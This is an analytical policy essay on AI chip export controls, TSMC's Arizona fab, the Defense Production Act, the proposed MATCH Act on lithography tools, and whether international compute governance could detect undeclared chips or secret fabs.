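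Both bills are in the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released that text on December 8. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up the next day, and both chambers still had to vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days. The bill will probably pass, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but none of the three measures was law as of December 9.

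### Where the control holds

American law has changed the behavior of the few companies that design and make advanced chips, wherever their factories are, and it did not need a leading-edge fab in the United States to do so. TSMC gave up one of its largest customers, Nvidia redesigned its products more than once, and Samsung lost most of the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory. Prices inside China also suggest that the controls work. According to Epoch, smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, which Chinese buyers would not pay if they could get all the chips they wanted.

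The control weakens after the first sale, when chips pass to server makers, resellers and data centers that BIS has too few people to monitor. With the Huawei dies, the failure came earlier, at the foundry, because TSMC made them for a customer it had not checked well enough. Those dies may have provided about as much computing power as all the accelerators smuggled into China in two years. Better checks at a handful of foundries could therefore prevent as large a loss as tracking accelerators across thousands of data centers. The 2025 foundry rule applies equally in Hsinchu and Phoenix.

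## Whether factories at home give a government more control over AI

American export law already binds chipmakers in Taiwan, so it isn't obvious that the United States would gain any control over AI by having the factories at home. The argument that it would rests on four premises:

1. Whoever can limit or inspect the output of AI chips can shape who builds the most capable AI.
2. A government has powers over a fab on its own soil that it lacks over one abroad.
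3. It would use those powers to govern AI.
4. The side effects of building national fabs do not cancel the gain.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that nations should make AI chips at home to secure their supply and strengthen their bargaining position. To control AI, it instead proposes treating chips somewhat like enriched uranium, by licensing sales and building security features into the chips' firmware. Both measures work regardless of where the chips are made.

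*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, because inspectors can watch a few plants more easily than many. The two positions conflict less over Arizona, where TSMC is still the manufacturer, than over what would happen if many countries built their own chip industries.

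### How much of the supply one fab controls

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators. A few companies make nearly all of these chips. A government that could count or stop all of that production would strongly influence who trained such models.

Control over one fab is much less useful. TSMC's Phoenix plant makes about a tenth of the company's N5-family wafers. Suppose that Washington controlled only that plant and shut out a developer that needed 5% of those wafers. The developer would turn to TSMC's other fabs, where it would need

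5 / 90 ≈ 5.6%

of the output. It might wait longer or pay a little more, but it would get its chips. Inspection has the same limit, because officials who counted every die in Phoenix would learn nothing about the other nine-tenths.

Data centers are a better place than chip factories to use domestic powers. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power, according to estimates that Pham and Scholten cite. Inspectors at data centers there could reach far more chips than inspectors at factories in Phoenix, and could also learn what customers were doing with the chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* adds that access to cloud computing can itself be a bottleneck, whoever owns the chips.

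### What location adds to legal reach

| Power | Over TSMC's fab in Phoenix | Over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Officials can enter with legal authority | Officials need consent |
| Court orders | Courts can bind the plant and its managers | Courts can act mainly through TSMC's American business |
| Priority orders | TSMC must fill government orders first | TSMC could refuse |
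| Seizure | Possible under narrow laws | None |
| Protection from a foreign cut-off | Production continues while supplies and staff last | Taiwan or a blockade could stop shipments |

Compute governance most needs the power to inspect, which a government can exercise more easily over factories at home. American officials can ask TSMC for records from Hsinchu and threaten to cut off its supply of chipmaking machines if it refuses, but they can't enter the fab and count the rejected dies. They could do so at TSMC's fab in Phoenix, although Congress would probably have to authorize routine inspections first.

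The Phoenix fab adds less to the power of American courts, because TSMC already had an American plant and American customers before it came to Phoenix. A judge could already fine the company or demand documents from its American subsidiary. The new fab puts more of TSMC's property and managers under the courts' jurisdiction, and lets courts directly order a production line to stop.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes priority orders. It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of others when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

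If the Pentagon ordered 100,000 accelerators, TSMC would have to make the dies before Apple's next phone chips. At 22 dies per wafer, the order would take about 4,500 wafers, or roughly a week of Phoenix's output. But the order would not bind packaging plants in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea, and the Pentagon would need their cooperation to turn the dies into accelerators.

The act also lets the government allocate materials and facilities. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), which applies the act to energy, quotes the main restriction. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. It must also find that it could not otherwise meet defense needs without badly disrupting that market. AI chips might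 pass that test during today's shortage. Priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the president could not make TSMC's Taiwanese engineers stay to fill a prioritized military order.

These powers depend on Congress renewing them. Most were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the administration still uses the act. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported on its use in October, and the Interior Department's rules date from December. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would restrict priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The restriction would be modest, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

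Seizure is probably the least useful power, though it sounds like the strongest. Officials who seized the Phoenix fab would need TSMC's engineers to run it and ASML to service its machines. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that authority lapse in June 1953, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2024). In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without permission from Congress. An older conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders.

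Domestic fabs protect a country from only some foreign supply cut-offs. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a dispute over a Korean court ruling on wartime forced labor. South Korea had plenty of fabs, but they needed those materials. Teece and Linden recount in *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* that some Japanese suppliers then built plants in South Korea to get around the restrictions, while Seoul encouraged local companies to develop substitutes. Japan announced only in 2023 that it would lift the restrictions. Fabs in Phoenix are exposed in the same way, and their suppliers are spread over more countries.

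The United States already has other ways to control AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most accelerators and must obey American law. With suitable legislation, Washington could require them to report every buyer, turn away a customer or add security features to their designs. Those rules would apply whether the accelerators were made in Hsinchu or Phoenix. Washington can also apply export controls to foreign fabs because they use American chipmaking machines and design software. It could use these powers to decide who gets AI chips across nearly the whole supply.

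A die made at TSMC's Phoenix factory is an American product, so US export law applies to it directly when the company flies it to Taiwan for packaging. Officials do not need to establish whether American technology helped make it. The practical gain is small, because American technology helps make almost every advanced die anyway.

A factory's location would matter most if relations between Taiwan and the United States broke down, or if the US government wanted to check production physically instead of trusting TSMC's records. It would also matter more to a country without a major AI chip designer like Nvidia. Teece and Linden describe Japan's position in chip design and design software as negligible. A domestic fab for AI chips would let the Japanese government inspect or delay foreign designers' orders, which it can't do now, though the designers could go elsewhere if other fabs had room.

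### Whether a government would use these powers to govern AI

American officials have promoted onshoring mainly as a way to secure the chip supply, create jobs and keep a technological lead. NIST, for example, presents TSMC's award as support for the AI boom and America's competitive edge. Compute governance aims to oversee AI developers and restrict them if necessary. That may sometimes require making or selling fewer AI chips, whereas onshoring succeeds when American factories make more of them.

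| Measure | Main published conditions | Condition on AI use or chip security |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CHIPS Act award | Construction and production milestones; limits on share buybacks and growth in China | None |
| Trade deal with Taiwan | Investment pledges; duty-free quotas for companies that build in the United States | None |
| Planned exemption from chip tariffs | Commitment to American manufacturing | None announced |
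| Licenses to sell H200s to China | Adequate American supply; security checks on buyers; testing in the United States | Yes |

The published terms of TSMC's award do not cover who may use its chips, which models those chips may train or what security features they must have. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the Taiwan deal, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, does not cover these either. The planned tariff exemption that Law360 reported would depend on where a company manufactures. The CHIPS Act's restrictions on China serve national security, but they limit where chipmaking capacity can grow, not how finished chips are used.

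The licenses for H200s are the exception, and they do not depend on onshoring. The US government attached the conditions to exports of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and it did so without paying for a factory.

Some supporters of onshoring would oppose stricter terms. The Hoover Institution recommends opening the process to companies from partner nations and says it "should not impose additional regulatory requirements". Foreign chipmakers already face higher costs in the United States, so stricter terms risk deterring them. But fabs already record the progress of every wafer, and having to report wafer and die counts would be a small burden compared with a 35% tax credit.

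A government could also later use its powers for purposes it didn't have in mind when it paid for the factories. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for vaccines, clean energy and minerals. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the act as a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention. That history makes it easier to imagine a president using the act at a chip factory after a serious AI accident.

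In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report large computing clusters and the training of very powerful models. Sastry and colleagues treat the order as a step toward knowing who can build frontier AI. It did not depend on domestic fabs, since the American companies it covered got almost all their chips from Taiwan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, shortly after the Phoenix plant began volume production.

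Paying for fabs may make a government less willing to restrict AI. The U.S. government owns almost a tenth of Intel, whose shares could lose value if its fabs had to turn away orders. The government also collects 25% on Nvidia H200 chips that pass through the country on their way to China. Officials can still put safety first, but they would have to give up revenue.

### More national fabs, weaker chokepoints

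*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip registries and export controls work only while advanced chipmaking is concentrated. How much a new fab reduces that concentration depends on who owns it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives scores of 8,100 for advanced packaging, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 2,030 for design software.

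Suppose TSMC makes 90% of leading-edge wafers, all of them in Taiwan, and then moves a tenth of that production to Arizona. Leaving out its small rivals, the scores are:

By company, before and after: 90² = 8,100

By country, before: 90² = 8,100

By country, after: 81² + 9² = 6,642

A regulator would have one more site to visit but would still deal with one manufacturer. If five countries each backed a national chipmaker and the five split the market equally, the score would fall to 5 × 20² = 2,000 by either measure. Any worldwide limit would then need the consent of five governments. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five agreed would be

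0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Real governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but one refusal could be enough to make the others withdraw.

Barnett would therefore use export controls to keep chipmaking machines from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, governments should allow the machines only into places likely to accept inspections under a future agreement. The United States would have to meet that condition too, and it has not offered to let anyone inspect its fabs.

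Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasonably reply that a country that relies on imported chips may lose them in a crisis, and that rival states can share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists even if each makes its own chips. Each state could license its own chip sales, as nuclear powers guard their own uranium. Licensing works against terrorists and smugglers, but it does not help when governments fear one another's AI projects, because each government would control the factories that supplied its own project.

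### Allies, power and the race

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have some influence over the United States because it needs their products. A complete American supply chain would reduce that influence and give them less reason to help with export controls. Teece and Linden argue that allied cooperation will not last if it only imposes costs on companies that do business with China. They also describe Japanese fears in 2021 that American subsidies would draw away Japan's chip-material suppliers. In a survey of 100 companies important to Japan's economic security, 59.5% reported higher costs from American trade measures and 33.8% from Chinese ones.

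Onshoring has not reduced these allies' influence much so far, because no project under construction would give the United States a complete chip supply chain. Each new fab in Phoenix adds to demand for Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Taiwan can also keep TSMC's newest processes at home under its N-1 rule. Teece and Linden would lower trade barriers among partners so that they gain from cooperating. TSMC's investment in Arizona fits that approach, but a broad tariff on allied chips would raise those barriers.

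Domestic fabs could also give one government, or one president, too much power over everyone's AI. Sastry and colleagues add that large companies could turn this control to their own advantage. A president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve wafers made in Phoenix for a favored AI company, claiming that national defense required it. Other countries would also have reason to worry. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group doubts the assumption in Washington that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American-controlled technology.

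The government has most of this power without domestic fabs, however. The withdrawn Diffusion rule would have capped chip purchases in most of the world even though nearly all the chips came from Taiwan. Domestic production removes Taiwan's ability to refuse an American demand, but that ability is a weak check because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense. Clear legal limits on the president's orders and independent review of those orders would do more to prevent abuse.

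More fabs could also speed up an AI race. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. Secretive investment in computing power could have a similar effect. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the dangers of four broad paths:

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
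|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which favors a halt. Domestic fabs would make a national project easier to supply but wouldn't commit anyone to one. The last row resembles Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to deter reckless AI projects by threatening to disable them. Barnett and Scher think such deterrence is stable only if countries can see what their rivals are doing. A secret domestic chip supply would make rivals' projects harder to see, while published production figures would help.

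TSMC's Arizona factories have probably added little to the AI race so far. The company would have built much of the same capacity elsewhere to meet demand, and memory and packaging limit how many accelerators the world can make. The effect would be larger if a government paid for complete production lines that no company would have built on its own.

### The Arizona fab as a test

TSMC's plant in Phoenix is a poor place to block a particular customer from getting AI chips. The plant ships dies to packaging plants, and TSMC may not know which data center will eventually use them. If Congress let the government deny chips to an AI company that had broken safety rules, officials would go to Nvidia, which decides who gets its accelerators.

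TSMC's Phoenix fab is a better place to check production. Inspectors could compare wafers, rejected dies and Nvidia's orders to look for undeclared chips. But TSMC has little to gain from hiding chips in Phoenix, where its largest customers and the American government would be watching. Inspectors there would have missed the worst known failure, in which two million dies reached Huawei, because it involved an older process that the Phoenix fab doesn't run.

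Three governments could stop or cripple the plant. The United States could order it closed, the Netherlands could block service on the lithography machines, and Taiwan could withhold engineers and new processes. Only the United States could send in inspectors without foreign permission. Locating the plant at home therefore gives the United States more control in this case, but only slightly more. The main practical use of that added control would be to test inspection methods that other countries might later accept.

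### Two rival blocs

Suppose the United States and its allies had one complete chip supply chain and China had another, so that neither side needed the other's machines, memory or software. Each side could inspect, ration or halt production at home. But American export controls would no longer limit what China could make, because Chinese fabs would not need anything from American suppliers.

Say the American bloc made 75% of the world's AI chips and the Chinese bloc 25%. If the first halved its production while the second changed nothing, the Chinese share of new chips would become

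25 / (37.5 + 25) = 40%

The American bloc would fully control its own factories but would be reluctant to cut their output, since each cut would help its rival catch up. Complete national control over chips would lead to restraint only if both sides agreed to limits and could check that the other was complying.

Such an agreement is conceivable. Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring their allies into one, and points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Two blocs are also much easier to bring together than five independent chipmaking powers. But inspectors would have to cover two complete supply chains, and neither side could enforce the agreement by cutting off a cheating rival's supplies, as today's concentrated chain allows.

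### A few fabs under international inspection

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put chip production under international inspection. Sastry and colleagues mention that an international AI project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, might share the cost of next-generation fabs. They call such a project one of the most radical expansions of international power in history, and warn that an oppressive government could come to dominate it.

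In this case, reliable access for inspectors matters more than whether any government has a fab at home. Locating a fab in a great power could even be a disadvantage, because that country's government could expel the inspectors and withstand the resulting sanctions. A smaller country would find that harder, but it would also be more vulnerable to pressure or attack.

The danger would be greatest if the host had the whole supply chain. A fab the size of TSMC's first one in Phoenix could make the dies for about 440,000 accelerators a month, more than four times the number needed for the larger training run in Barnett's estimate. If the host also had the memory and packaging plants, it could expel the inspectors and keep producing finished accelerators, whereas if those plants were in other countries, it would run short once its stocks were gone. International control would be safer if no country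 could make a complete AI accelerator alone, but the strongest supporters of onshoring want a complete domestic supply chain.

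## How long control over chip production can last

Export controls and factory inspections constrain a country only until it can do without the supply they cover. Nobody knows how long that would take for AI chips, and Barnett and Scher list the time a country would need to make its own as an open research question. A country can shorten its dependence by learning to make the chips, and AI developers shorten every country's dependence when they find ways to build the same system with less computing power.

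A simple formula combines the two effects. Let R be the computing power a project needs divided by what the country can supply for itself. If that supply doubles every a years and the need halves every b years, the control lasts

T = log₂R / (1/a + 1/b)

Suppose a project needs 64 times what the country can supply, a gap of six doublings, and supply doubles every two years. If the need stays the same, the control lasts 6/0.5 = 12 years. If the need also halves every year, the gap closes by 1.5 doublings a year, and the control lasts 6/1.5 = 4 years.

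How long control over chip production can last depends on its purpose. Training a model with a fixed capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, takes less computing power over time. Matching the best models takes more, because the computing power used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. If China's own supply doubled only once a year, China would fall further behind the frontier but would still eventually reach any fixed capability.

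### Chinese chips without EUV

China's most advanced foundry, SMIC, has to print its chips with the older DUV machines. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly kλ/A. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, A (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.28:

DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

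EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 11 nm

The DUV figure is for an immersion machine, which raises A by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. To print finer lines, SMIC splits one pattern into several exposures and aligns each with the last to within a few nanometers. The extra steps take machine time and can ruin dies. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% would survive them.

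In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on N+3, the most advanced Chinese process yet. N+3 was denser than SMIC's 7 nm generation but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on AI chips had reached about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier but still below the usual range for advanced nodes. SMIC may well have improved since, but in October 2026 IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) still described Chinese production on DUV machines as more expensive and lower-yielding.

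Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control office, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected memory to limit production. It forecast that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, would produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

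An Ascend 910C has two dies, each with roughly a third of an H100's processing power, so the estimates can be put in a common unit:

| Estimate from | Year | Output | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 chips at most | 133,000 |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg | 2026 | 1.6 million dies | 533,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 chips | 167,000 |

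Kessler had a reason to give a low number because he was defending the controls, while Huawei gains customers by promising a high one. Even Huawei's number is small compared with the rest of the world's. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's full plan would supply 2.4% of the computing power added in 2026 if that total doubles during the year, or about 1% if it keeps doubling every seven months. In late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly expected Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

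Huawei also made some of its chips with foreign parts. TSMC unknowingly made it two million dies, enough for a million 910Cs, and Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung memory just before the 2024 controls. As those stocks run out, production will depend on SMIC for dies and CXMT for memory, and memory looks like the tighter limit.

China would gain most from having its own EUV machine, but that is probably years away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that chipmakers used in volume. China can go faster because it knows that the technology works and has hired engineers who built it, but getting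 from one good chip to thousands of wafers a week would still take much more work.

### Controls on chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking machines can have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips, because the machines stay in use much longer. In 2019 the Netherlands, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese fabs and barred Americans from supporting those fabs without a license. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with narrower rules. The Dutch rules require licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

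These rules still let China buy a lot of chipmaking equipment. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 such machines now seem to be running in Chinese fabs. American toolmakers resent being treated differently from their foreign competitors. The Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group, complains in its *STATEMENT* on new legislation that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service tools in China that American companies are not allowed to.

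A lithography machine needs regular servicing to stay accurate. Its laser wears out, its optics degrade and its moving stages drift, so ASML supplies replacement parts, software updates and engineers. If 15% of the 300 machines broke down permanently each year without this support, 133 would be left after five years, or more if Chinese engineers kept some running with parts from other machines.

That would hurt Chinese chipmaking as a whole, but AI chips need surprisingly few machines. By the formula for dies per wafer, a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies of 665 mm², of which 32 work at a 40% yield. Huawei's 1.6 million dies then take 50,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures and a machine can do 3,000 a day, the total is

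50,000 × 60 / (3,000 × 365) ≈ 2.7 machines

A real fab would need several times that many machines, because it keeps spares and dedicates some machines to particular layers. But China could still lose most of its 300 machines and keep making AI chips at this rate if it prioritized them over chips for cars and appliances. It would have to keep the best machines, because repeated exposures tolerate very little drift. A ban on servicing would therefore be more effective at stopping Chinese AI chip production from growing than at ending it.

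### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close the gap between American and allied rules. It mainly targets new sales of immersion DUV machines to China and the upkeep of those already there. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that endorses the bill, summarizes its central terms in *H.R. 8170 / S. 4281, Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would get 150 days to match American restrictions. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own jurisdiction to their machines.

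The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee by the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, has the most detailed public wording. Officials would have 90 days to list the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. American diplomats would ask allies to apply export controls on the listed tools to all of China, refuse most sales of any equipment to the listed plants, and require licenses for servicing equipment there. This version gave allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, though press reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

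After the deadline, the United States could restrict foreign equipment bound for the listed plants if the equipment contained any controlled American content. ASML would have trouble avoiding this restriction because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its DUV machines. An ally could have the American controls lifted by later adopting matching ones.

The substitute would require officials to repeat their review every year and, when deciding what counts as a chokepoint, to consider whether China already makes comparable tools in high volume. The act would expire after five years.

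A deadline gives Chinese companies time to stock up. China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026) reports that ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025. If a fifth went to China, ASML would at that rate deliver about 23 more there in 150 days, or 37 in 240 days, not counting any rush of orders.

Supporters argue that the bill targets China's weakest point. IO+ reports that FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to "for years to come", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The forecast is reasonable for new tools, but it doesn't account for the 300 machines China already has.

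The Dutch government objects mainly to being told what its companies may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise and unnecessary", according to Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) adds that the Dutch are working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media article, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

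ASML could also lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+. China accounts for about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Japanese toolmakers such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business too. Companies might also be unable to comply with both foreign sanctions and Chinese rules, since China adopted rules in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with such sanctions.

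On December 8, 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the bill too broad and said it might be left out of the annual defense bill. The negotiated text released late that day included it, but exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix, from the new equipment controls, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The act was not yet law on December 9, and Techkoll mentions concern that Congress might tie the defense bill to a stopgap budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

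### Whether controls slow China or speed its independence

ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking. Other critics made a similar argument in IO+, warning that Chinese engineers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. The argument has some merit, because before the controls a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven Chinese machine when it could buy a better one from abroad. Now it may have to use the Chinese machine, which would give Chinese toolmakers the customers and practice they lacked.

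But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has subsidized toolmakers since. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, selling the machines earns ASML several years of revenue but doesn't make China any less determined to make its own chips.

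Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose that controls cut China's current output of AI computing power to a quarter of what it would have been, but also speed up its growth, so that output doubles every 18 months instead of every 24. Output with controls catches up when

2^(t/1.5) = 4 × 2^(t/2)

which gives t = 12 years. If controls sped up the doubling to once a year, China would catch up after only four years and be ahead from then on.

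These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Four years of acceleration on that scale seems unlikely, because money and determination can't quickly replace tacit knowledge, as Intel's troubles showed. The controls have probably slowed China so far and will probably keep doing so into the early 2030s. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how far AI advances before then. Someone who expects decisive advances by 2030 has little reason to care about Chinese toolmakers in 2038, but ASML's warning matters more if progress is slow.

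Losing the allies' cooperation might shorten the life of the controls more than any Chinese breakthrough would. The United States depends on ASML's EUV machines too. A Dutch government that felt cheated could do only the minimum the law required, or try to remove American parts from ASML's machines. Removing them would take many years, but it would permanently weaken American legal authority over the machines.

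### When AI needs fewer chips

Even perfect control over Chinese chipmaking would lose its value if a dangerous system needed only a few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten study this problem for international agreements that restrict AI above a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored data centers from breaking the rules
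- making sure that all new chips go to monitored data centers
- finding existing chips that nobody declared

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the threshold must fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working.

They find no clear point at which monitoring known data centers stops working as the threshold falls. Inspectors watch every chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. More sites would need inspectors, which would raise the cost. Tracking new chips from the fab also still works at a lower threshold, although stealing a few in transit becomes more serious when a few are enough to reach it.

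Finding undeclared computing power fails first. Smaller sites use less electricity, employ fewer people and look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training:

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in a 30-day training run | Chance of finding an unconcealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁶ | High |
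| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁵ | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁴ | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²³ | Very low |

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Four of the eight proposals compared would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷ in two others. A developer would need almost a million H100s to reach 10²⁷ in a month, and satellites would easily find a site that large. Reaching the draft treaty's limit in a month would take only about 1,000 H100s, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small. Developers could also use fewer chips by training for longer, since 1,000 chips running for ten months do as much work as 10,000 running for one.

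The computing power needed for a given AI capability could fall quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for even after a careful search of ownership records. Time would help inspectors, because old chips fail and tracking would prevent their replacement, but it wouldn't help enough. If 90% of the hidden chips had stopped working after five years, 100,000 would remain, and each could contribute about 180 times as much toward the same capability as it does now.

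Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point of 10,000 H100s is less certain than it may look in the table. It rests on one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. They also leave out politics and law. An agreement could fail because governments refused to admit inspectors, long before it failed for technical reasons.

### Could anyone build a secret fab?

Control over production depends on inspectors knowing about every fab. Koopmanschap and Barten say that fabs able to make frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true for several years.

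To supply 10,000 H100-equivalents a year with dies like Huawei's, a secret fab would need to make 30,000 good dies, which takes about 940 wafers at a 40% yield. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix makes that many wafers in a day and a half. A secret fab would still be difficult because even a tiny production line needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does, along with clean rooms, very pure chemicals and engineers with years of experience. Its owner would also need about 120,000 stacks of HBM and a plant to package them with the dies, and so would have to hide three kinds of factory or divert parts from declared ones.

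Two Chinese projects suggest that a single machine in a guarded laboratory is much easier to hide than a factory full of them. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. Huawei had hidden its ownership of the fabs but not the fabs themselves, and the industry found out while some were still under construction. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen was completed in early 2025 and stayed out of the news for most of a year.

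Koopmanschap and Barten's claim therefore holds for chips as good as Nvidia's latest, which need EUV machines that ASML can account for one by one. It is weaker for chips like Huawei's, which can be made with DUV machines. China already has hundreds of these, many in fabs that make ordinary products, and a government could move a few without anyone abroad noticing. The resulting chips would be slow and expensive, but they become more useful as the threshold falls.

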